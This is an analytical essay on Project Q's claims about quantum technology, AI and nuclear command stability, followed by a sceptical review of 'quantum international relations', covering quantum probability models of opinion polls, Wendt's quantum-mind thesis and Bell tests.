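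Hayes worried first that quantum technology could break the codes that authenticate orders and unlock weapons. He called this threat "apparently relatively near-term" but did not say which kinds of code nuclear forces use. The threat depends heavily on the kind of code, because Shor's algorithm does not help break secret codes that both ends received in advance, for example on a card in a safe. Hayes also suggested that the great powers might rebuild their systems with entanglement and quantum encryption.

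Der Derian's argument about inequality between states is stronger. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and by his count at least four of them are party to the Korean conflict. If only the richest can protect their communications, a weaker state may fear losing control of its arsenal in a crisis and use it first. This argument doesn't depend on any particular quantum breakthrough, because any technology that exposes one side's command system and not the other's could have the same effect.

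### From better sensors to automated decisions

AI appears in the paper only in a single passage about sensors. Hayes wrote that quantum sensors and clocks might let a state track submerged submarines and nuclear-armed drones, and find the underground command posts and missile sites of China and North Korea. Governments that could no longer hide these forces and sites might then have seconds instead of minutes to decide. Human brains are too slow to process so much information in that time, so AI systems might replace them.

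Each step is open to doubt, starting with the sensors. Even much better sensors would detect submarines from only slightly farther away, and buried command posts are also hard to detect. A cavern of 10,000 cubic metres in solid rock weakens gravity by about two parts in a hundred million 100 metres away, which a very good instrument on the ground might detect. From an aircraft ten kilometres up, the effect is ten thousand times smaller, so the searcher would need to bring the sensor close to the site, over defended territory.

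It is even harder to see how the time to respond would fall to seconds, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a sensor that locates its target does not make it fly faster. Hayes does not explain the mechanism, but better sensors could plausibly shorten the time by exposing submarines. A country with hidden submarines can wait out an attack and respond hours or days later. If it can no longer hide them, it may feel that it has to fire before the enemy's warheads land. That would be a serious loss of safety, but it would cut the time from days to minutes rather than seconds, and countries with fixed silos have faced the same pressure for decades.

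Krause, Peh and Warren give a further reason for caution in *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, a brief for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They cite Christopher Chyba's observation that long-range ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speeds, so it is unclear whether newer hypersonic weapons change strategic decisions. A technology can greatly change how forces operate without changing what leaders decide.

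The last step, from time pressure to automation, has some experimental support. Krause and colleagues describe a wargame in which some teams had cyber vulnerabilities in their NC3. Those teams were willing to "sacrifice safety and control" by relying on automation and "dead hand" orders, under which forces retaliate even if their leaders are dead. But they did so to send a stronger deterrent signal, whereas Hayes had expected automation because people think too slowly. The players were also protecting themselves against hackers, and they did not face the real consequences of their decisions.

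Automation can also proceed without quantum sensors. The Livermore brief describes Russia's quantum capabilities as rudimentary and unlikely to have strategic effects, but it predicts that Russia will add AI to its early-warning systems, which Russian leaders think would make their arsenal less vulnerable. For China, the brief raises the possibility that AI-enabled systems will be less risk-averse than human decision-makers, which could make pre-emptive strikes more likely.

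Hayes also did not say how much the machines would take over beyond processing information. A program that sorts radar signals and shows an officer a clearer picture could give leaders more time to think. It becomes dangerous if leaders have to accept its results without checking them, and far more dangerous if it can release weapons itself. A government short of time could also disperse its forces or give human commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, though the second option makes unauthorised use more likely.

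Hayes called his estimates "guesstimates" and pointed out that they held everything else constant, when AI, drones and quantum technology would all be changing together. He called the net effects of more accurate missiles, which might tempt a state to strike first or deter its enemies from doing so, "purely speculative". In a note he warned against the hype that quantum computers would solve the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through many points, though he thought they might find somewhat better routes for bombers and cruise missiles. He was less cautious about weapons, imagining quantum-driven swarms and fogs that would attack particular people or even particular body parts, without explaining how they would work.

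### Two proposals for stability

The paper's ending is more hopeful than its passage on AI. Hayes thought quantum technology might make nuclear conflicts more stable, at least in the short term, and he made two practical proposals.

One of Hayes's proposals was a norm against attacking the leaders of nuclear-armed states. He cited as a precedent the promise in American and Soviet arms treaties not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", the satellites and other instruments each side used to check compliance. A government that did not expect to be killed in the opening minutes would have less reason to hurry or to set up a dead hand. But the same leaders usually direct the conventional war too, so an enemy has a strong motive to attack them. The merging of command systems that Hayes describes also makes the norm harder to observe. The precedent has weakened since he wrote,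 because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

His other proposal was an independent early-warning center that would combine data from many sensors and share its findings with all nuclear-armed states. He was thinking partly of false alarms set off by storms on social media. Quantum communication might assure each government that nobody had forged the center's messages. This is the better idea, though the quantum part adds little. Digital signatures built on post-quantum cryptography can already show that a message is genuine, and neither method can show that its senders were honest or that their sensors worked. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build a joint center in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but political obstacles kept it from opening.

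### Quantum-AI convergence in 2026

The 2018 forum's notice used "convergence" without defining it. Wenting He's *Entangled Frontiers* (2026), a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines quantum-AI convergence as a relationship in which progress in each field speeds up the other and the two together may do things that neither could do alone.

AI already helps to build quantum machines. In the best superconducting processors, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of operations on pairs of qubits go wrong, and useful work in chemistry will probably require an error rate near 0.0001 per cent. Error correction is meant to close the gap. The machine repeatedly checks groups of qubits for errors, and before more build up, a program must infer from the results which errors probably occurred. Machine learning suits this task because it can learn the noise patterns of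 a particular device. It can also separate a quantum magnetometer's faint signal from the background, and magnetic navigation systems that use this technique are beginning to reach the market.

Hayes introduced AI at the end of his argument, as a replacement for overwhelmed officers, but the sensors themselves will probably need AI before they can work outside a laboratory.

Researchers in quantum machine learning hope that models run on quantum computers will represent complicated probability distributions more efficiently than ordinary models, or match them with fewer parameters. Wenting He found no real-world demonstration of such a model outperforming the best classical AI. One reason is that a quantum computer must first encode ordinary data in quantum states. If reading in a billion numbers takes about a billion steps, the loading can use up whatever time the calculation saves. According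 to the primer, quantum machines are therefore likely to help most with small datasets and specific, very demanding calculations. A nuclear warning system must sort a large amount of sensor data at once, so any AI that takes over from its officers will most likely run on ordinary chips.

Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, are far more optimistic. They expect advanced AI to use quantum computation and to gain "transformative abilities" from it, including ultraprecise sensing and realistic simulation of complex natural phenomena. Hartmut Neven founded Google's quantum computing laboratory, so he has a stake in the prediction. However, they define "Quantum AI" only as AI with access to quantum computing resources, which would include an ordinary AI system that occasionally sends a chemistry problem to a quantum machine. That could well happen without quantum computing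 speeding up the AI itself.

The UNIDIR primer's military examples are satellite-free navigation, cyber operations and drones. Nuclear command is not among them, but the primer describes a long-term scenario close to Hayes's, in which quantum sensors feed a command system, quantum-accelerated AI interprets the data, and autonomous weapons respond faster than today's AI allows. According to the primer, such scenarios are largely speculative, and the near- and medium-term effects are expected to be incremental. It does not support the forum's promise of changes more profound than the last century's. It does report that discussion of the subject has gathered momentum only in recent years, so Der Derian was early in raising it in 2016.

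Wenting He adds a danger that Hayes had not considered. After an ordinary AI system makes a mistake, investigators can inspect its logs, freeze the model and replay the event. Measurement destroys a quantum state, so investigators could not recover the intermediate steps of a quantum calculation in the same way. They could still record the inputs and outputs and rerun the calculation many times to see how often it gave the same answer, but that might not be enough for an inquiry into a false nuclear alarm.

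AI can also threaten encryption without a quantum computer. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards. Anthropic's earlier *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

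### Carnegie's return to nuclear risk

Carnegie Corporation of New York has since funded research on several of the questions Hayes raised. In October 2025, its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced awards to seven organisations, after a call for projects on how space technology, AI, cyberspace and quantum technology affect nuclear risk. The US$3.2 million is more than two and a half times the US$1.2 million that the University of Sydney reported for Project Q in 2019.

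The Federation of American Scientists received $500,000 to study threats to mobile launchers on land and at sea, the forces that Hayes feared sensors would expose. The Rhode Island School of Design received the same amount for work on how leaders make nuclear decisions in a crisis. The Arms Control Association and two partners, including the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, also received $500,000, for safety recommendations on AI in nuclear operations. Quantum technology was one of the four fields in the call, but none of the seven project descriptions mentions it by name.

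## Quantum physics as a way of thinking about world politics

Project Q's second ambition was for scholars to use quantum ideas to understand world politics, which did not depend on anyone building a quantum computer. Der Derian and Wendt called this "quantizing international relations". They made the case for it in a 2020 special issue of the journal *Security Dialogue* and in a book that grew out of that issue, *Quantum International Relations: A Human Science for World Politics* (2022). *Quantizing international relations* (Der Derian and Wendt, 2020), the introduction to the journal issue, says that near-simultaneous connections create "global entanglements" and that ubiquitous media produce "profound observer-effects". Der Derian and Wendt did not offer a single theory, and their contributors disagree about what "quantum" means when it describes people and states.

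### The case against Newton

In their World Economic Forum article, Der Derian and Foldy complained that scholars of international security still pictured states as "billiard balls", "black boxes" or "rational actors", images borrowed from classical physics, economics and other sciences. In the billiard-ball image, a state is solid, nothing inside it matters, and it moves when another state hits it. Der Derian told E-International Relations that this leaves out the non-state actors and mediating forces that are always involved. Physicists gave up the classical picture a century ago for a theory in which chance, relations and observation are basic, and he thinks scholars of politics should do the same.

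The complaint about billiard balls is fair, but it isn't a reason to turn to quantum physics. A model can include companies, television networks and rival ministries and still be classical. Newton's physics is already relational, since every body attracts every other. The weather obeys classical laws, yet forecasters can't reliably predict it more than a couple of weeks ahead. The rational actor comes mainly from economics, and psychologists have done much to discredit it without drawing on physics.

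Quantum theory therefore has to offer something that these other repairs lack. Its contribution depends on how an author uses it, and writers often fail to distinguish three uses. Some borrow quantum terms as metaphors. Others use the mathematics of quantum probability to model human judgment, without making claims about physics. Wendt claims that people literally are quantum systems.

### Quantum terms as metaphor

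Much of the Oxford book uses quantum vocabulary without equations. Mark Salter, for example, writes of the "superpositionality of sovereignty" in Canada, where Inuit and official Canadian ideas of law and justice exist side by side. The phrase conveys that neither set of ideas gives a complete account. But a superposition ends when someone measures it, whereas Inuit ideas of justice do not disappear when a Canadian court gives a ruling. Lawyers already call this situation legal pluralism, a term that does not misleadingly imply that a ruling would end it.

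In *Why the Temporal Turn in IR Should Care About Quantum Theory*, McIntosh (2022) uses quantum measurement as a model for how scholars affect what they study. He argues that scholars who call an act of violence a war help to make it one, and he notes that Russia's foreign ministry cited the political scientist John Mearsheimer to justify invading Ukraine. Theories do change the world they describe, but they do so because officials read them, and sociologists have studied self-fulfilling prophecies since the 1940s without needing quantum mechanics.

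Several critics have made this kind of objection. Murphy (2022) answers three of them in *The Cost of Quantizing*, a doctoral thesis sympathetic to the quantum approach. Patrick Thaddeus Jackson found Wendt's picture of people shaped by their relations very similar to ideas that feminists and constructivists, including Wendt himself, had brought into the field decades earlier. Bentley Allan worried that theorists would force their ideas into quantum forms. Laura Sjoberg saw much of feminist theory reproduced without its political commitments, and feared that the prestige of physics would again push other kinds of knowledge aside.

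Murphy replies that all three weigh the benefit of adding physics against the effort of learning it, even though scholars already think in Newtonian terms without noticing. He argues that the proper comparison is with what scholars miss by staying Newtonian. He tries to show this with cases such as "track two" diplomacy, in which people without official authority hold talks across a conflict. In his view, only a quantum version of game theory fully captures its logic.

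Murphy's reply works against someone who still holds the billiard-ball model, in which states are self-contained units that collide, but Jackson and Sjoberg don't hold it. For them, the opportunity cost of a quantum approach is the value of the best alternative they would give up, which is the relational theory they already have. Murphy would need to show that a quantum account of track two diplomacy explains something that relational theory misses.

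Der Derian's interviewer also raised the danger that quantum physics could become as tyrannical in the field as earlier scientific models had been. He acknowledged the charge of "science envy" but replied that physics and philosophy had been linked from the start, with Bohr and Heisenberg writing philosophy and philosophers such as Henri Bergson engaging with the new physics. He wanted scholars to engage with science while being wary of scientism. He partly blamed the Sokal hoax for making quantum physics taboo among non-physicists. In 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal had persuaded a cultural studies journal to publish a parody full of nonsense about quantum gravity. The taboo is a problem for Der Derian, but the hoax also showed how easily editors can be impressed by physics they cannot check.

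Jairus Grove, a Project Q co-investigator, dissented in his article for the special issue, *Bringing the world back in* (2020). He asked where quantum thinking belongs among other kinds of knowledge and questioned its special authority for the social sciences. The article reconstructs the conversation between the first quantum physicists and the philosophers who informed them. This supports Der Derian's history but weakens the reason for turning to physics. If philosophers were already discussing these ideas about relations and observation, political theorists can take them directly from philosophy.

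### Quantum probability without quantum physics

A separate group of researchers uses the mathematics of quantum theory without the physics. One of them, Andrei Khrennikov, calls such models "quantum-like" and reserves "quantum" for physics. Their best evidence comes from opinion polls, where the order of the questions can change the answers. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites an American poll from December 2008 in which 78 per cent of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The figure was 88 per cent when the interviewer had just asked about George W. Bush's performance as president.

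In a quantum model, a person's state of mind is an arrow, and each question is a pair of perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no. The closer the arrow lies to an axis, the likelier that answer. (The probability is the square of the cosine of the angle between them.) Giving the answer then turns the arrow to lie along the axis. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* applies this to questions about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Suppose that the Gore axes are at 45 degrees to the Clinton axes and that a respondent's arrow lies along "yes" for Clinton:

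- If the interviewer starts with Clinton, she is certain to say yes.
- If the interviewer starts with Gore, she says yes or no with equal probability. Either answer turns her arrow by 45 degrees, so she now has only an even chance of saying yes to Clinton.

The model also makes a less obvious prediction, called the "QQ equality". The share of people who call Clinton honest and Gore dishonest, plus the share who say the reverse, should be the same whichever question comes first. In the example, this total is one half in both orders. The prediction contains no adjustable numbers, so researchers cannot tune it to fit the data. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) reports that the prediction had statistical support across 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 respondents each.

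That record is impressive, but much more ordinary models can match it. Suppose one respondent in five wants to seem consistent and repeats their first answer, while everyone else gives their private opinion. If 50 per cent privately think Clinton is honest and 70 per cent think Gore is, then 54 per cent will call Clinton honest when asked about him second, and 66 per cent will call Gore honest when asked about him second. The order of the questions therefore affects the results, but the QQ equality still holds, because in either order the people who give one yes and one no are exactly four-fifths of those who privately hold mixed views. The Bush poll also has an ordinary explanation, since the first question reminded people of an unpopular president. Its published percentages are not enough to test the equality, which requires the pair of answers each person gave, for both question orders.

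The models also have known failures. According to *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015), the equality almost holds for a poll about Clinton and Gore but clearly fails for one about the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson. Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer, who derived the equality, attribute this failure to background information that respondents received during the survey, because the prediction assumes that only the previous question changes a person's state. That explanation is reasonable if researchers decide which polls qualify before they look at the answers. Otherwise they could use it to excuse any failure. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* applies the same equality to a well-known error, in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank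 teller, and concludes that the models do not explain it.

Repeated questions pose another difficulty. In the example above, a respondent who says yes to Clinton and then answers the Gore question should have an even chance of saying no to Clinton when asked again. Khrennikov, Basieva, Busemeyer and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, objected that for many questions people can be expected to give the same answer again, and that conventional quantum models cannot produce both this repetition and order effects. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, later asked 325 participants about one issue, then another, then the first again, using 12 sets of issues. They found support for the quantum prediction that the question in between makes the repeated answer less certain.

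Quantum probability is thus a scientific theory of judgment that data could prove wrong. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) states that data that break the QQ equality cannot come from the standard kind of quantum measurement. But the theory's successes so far concern individuals answering questionnaires. A cabinet deciding whether to go to war argues, reads intelligence reports and bargains, and a model in which an arrow turns when someone answers a pollster is far from describing that process.

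### Wendt's "walking wave functions"

Wendt uses this research as evidence for a much bolder claim. In *Quantum Mind and Social Science* (2015), he argued that people are "walking wave functions" (a wave function is the mathematical description of a quantum system). He said he meant this as a realist claim about what people are, though he allowed that readers could take the book as an interesting analogy. The philosopher Daniel Little collected Wendt's boldest statements in *Wendt’s strong claims about quantum consciousness* (2016), including the claim that all intentional phenomena (beliefs, desires and the like) are quantum mechanical.

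The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing in social life can violate the laws of physics.
2. Social scientists assume that people are conscious and act for reasons.
3. Classical physics has no room for consciousness.
4. Quantum physics may have room for it, because observation plays a special part in the theory, and experiments on judgment fit quantum probability.
5. So people are probably quantum systems, and their minds can be entangled through language and shared ideas.

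Most social scientists would accept the first two steps. The third is a respectable position in philosophy, but a failure to explain consciousness classically is not evidence that quantum physics explains it. The fourth step has two faults. In most interpretations of quantum mechanics, an ordinary detector can serve as the observer without a mind present. The standard book on quantum models of judgment also contains no explicit claim to describe how the brain works, as the Cambridge physicist Matthew Donald pointed out in a review written in 2016.

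Donald objects mainly to the wave functions. He agrees that a human body has a quantum state, but physicists distinguish pure states, which are wave functions, from mixed states, which are collections of many pure ones. Mixing suppresses the interference and entanglement that Wendt relies on. Entropy, S = k log N, measures how mixed a state is, where k is Boltzmann's constant and N is the minimum number of pure states in the collection. For 75 kilograms of water at body temperature, S is about 3.0 × 10⁵ joules per kelvin, which makes N a 1 followed by roughly 9 × 10²⁷ zeros, compared with an N of 1 for a wave function.

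The biologists and physicists at Q3 argued over a related problem, decoherence in warm, wet brains. The physicist Max Tegmark had estimated that the surroundings would destroy a superposition in the brain within 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Two replies soon followed. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* revised his figures for microtubules, the tiny protein tubes inside cells, and argued that superpositions there could last long enough to affect thought. Henry Stapp, in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), accepted that decoherence is strong and said his own quantum theory of mind was built on it.

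Neither reply successfully defends Wendt's theory. Stapp's theory gives up the large-scale coherence that Wendt's requires, and a superposition in a microtubule would not establish coherence on that scale. Donald accepts that small, well-isolated biological systems may use quantum effects, and cites the magnetic compass of birds, where coherence might last hundreds of microseconds. Wendt considered the idea that quantum effects in the brain are confined to such systems, but rejected it as too weak.

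Political scientists have been just as critical. In *Our place in the universe*, Kydd (2022) found that Wendt's claims rested on flawed interpretations of quantum theory, fringe literatures and almost mystical uses of quantum vocabulary. In *Distinguishing two (unsound) arguments for quantum social science*, Jaksland (2023) separated Wendt's argument from physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad's and rejected both.

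Wendt answered his critics in the same symposium as Kydd's article. *Why IR scholars should care about quantum theory, part I* argues that the burden of proof should not fall only on Wendt, because the classical default has failed crucial tests. *Why IR scholars should care about quantum theory, part II* proposes a thought experiment in which social scientists translate their theories into physical terms and see whether classical physics allows what they assume. This exercise is awkward for anyone who says that social science rests on classical physics, but Jackson makes no such claim. He thinks scholars can study war, trade and torture without first settling the physics of consciousness, and Wendt's test gives him no reason to change his mind.

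Wendt accepts that quantum social scientists must eventually show that their approach explains international politics better than a classical one. His 2015 book could not do that because it does not really engage with the study of international relations, as McIntosh, a sympathetic reader, observed.

### A viral post and a Bell test

Der Derian also makes a literal claim, telling E-International Relations that the interconnectivity, simultaneity and ubiquity of global media had produced "very real quantum effects". The University of Sydney gives the example of a single tweet or video that prompts protests around the world, and describes humanity as "entangled like never before". There is a precise test for entanglement, so the comparison can be made more specific.

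In a Bell test, named after the physicist John Bell, two distant laboratories each receive one particle of a pair. Each laboratory chooses at random between two measurements and records +1 or −1. Call the possible results A and A′ in one laboratory, and B and B′ in the other. After many pairs, the physicists work out the average product for each combination of measurements and calculate:

S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′

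If the particles carry predetermined results with them, S cannot exceed 2. For each pair, the sum is A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′). Since B and B′ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the sum is 2 or −2. Entangled particles can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. Experimenters have measured values above 2 with the laboratories so far apart that a signal travelling at the speed of light could not carry one side's choice to the other in time.

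A viral post spreads entirely by signals. It reaches a student in Cairo through cables and servers, and it stops if the government cuts the connection. Two crowds that react alike to the same video are like the holders of two envelopes with matching cards, and such correlations never raise S above 2. If the crowds can also message each other during the test, they can raise S to 4, because each side can adjust its answers to the other's questions. A high score among people on social media would therefore prove only that they were in touch. To support Der Derian's claim, someone would have to cut two groups off from each other, ask both randomly chosen questions and still get an S above 2, and he cites no experiment that did this.

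The "observer effect" of round-the-clock news has an equally ordinary cause, which is that politicians know the cameras are there. Der Derian also lists tunnelling, which he explains as the ability to communicate through barriers. In physics, tunnelling means that a particle sometimes gets past a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. This has little in common with a message getting past a censor.

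The University of Sydney's account of the special issue treats money in a similar way. Money joins an abstract number to an object that somebody owns. According to the account, this reflects the wave-particle duality of quantum physics, so money can be considered "a quantum system scaled up to the global level". But having two aspects is not enough to make something a quantum system, since a book also has two, a price and a weight. Physicists speak of wave-particle duality because of experiments in which they send electrons one at a time through two slits towards a screen. Each electron lands at a single spot, but over time the spots build up into stripes, and some places that electrons reach when one slit is open receive almost none when both are. For money, the equivalent would be a payment that people make when only one of two routes is available but stop making when both are, with hesitation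 and confusion ruled out as causes.

David Orrell's chapter in the Oxford book uses quantum mathematics to describe money, and he writes of money's "own version of quantum properties". As a quantum-like model, this is a reasonable proposal, and economists can test whether it predicts prices better than their usual methods. It does not support the idea that a bank balance is physically in a superposition.

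### Reception in 2025 and 2026

Chengxin Pan's August 2025 *Review* of the Oxford book for E-International Relations calls it an "incredible intellectual feast" and probably still the only edited volume on the subject. On its *Quantum International Relations* page, the site summarizes Pan as concluding that the book's complexity may limit its impact beyond an "already-converted scholarly circle".

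Pan belongs to that circle. *Enfolding wholes in parts* (Pan, 2020) had already applied quantum holography to the relation between wholes and parts in world politics. Murphy worked for *Security Dialogue*, whose editor, Salter, supervised his thesis. *The Quantum Turn in International Relations* (Zeggagh, 2025) reviewed the Oxford book together with an earlier book by Murphy and placed them among the few works in this line of inquiry.

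Philosophers of science remain unconvinced. Evangelopoulos, Arageorgis and Benetatos (2025), in *Quantum Tunneling to the Pacific?*, argue that Wendt often fails to give precise arguments, misunderstands some of the physics and draws on too many incompatible theories. They say his speculations are detached from real scientific work, such as the physics of complex systems, which studies how new kinds of behaviour emerge from many interacting parts. Their most damaging criticism is that his program has no clear core, and so no criteria for telling success from failure. Researchers who test the QQ equality do have such a criterion.

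Others are still taking up the approach. *Observation, Indeterminacy, and Discontinuous Explanation*, a June 2026 preprint, proposes a "Quantum-Continuity Model" for situations in which a forecast changes what it forecasts, as when a warning about a bank starts a run on it. *International Economic Law and Quantum Theory* extends quantum ideas to the law of the world economy. An article on The Forge, an Australian defence website, recommends a "quantum statecraft narrative" on the grounds that classical theories are too linear and rigid to explain how states behave or to extrapolate what may happen. It stresses that several states of affairs may be possible at once and that statecraft is a matter of probabilities. Intelligence analysts already forecast in probabilities, and in a crisis over Taiwan they would still have to estimate the chance of war from ships, speeches and past behaviour.
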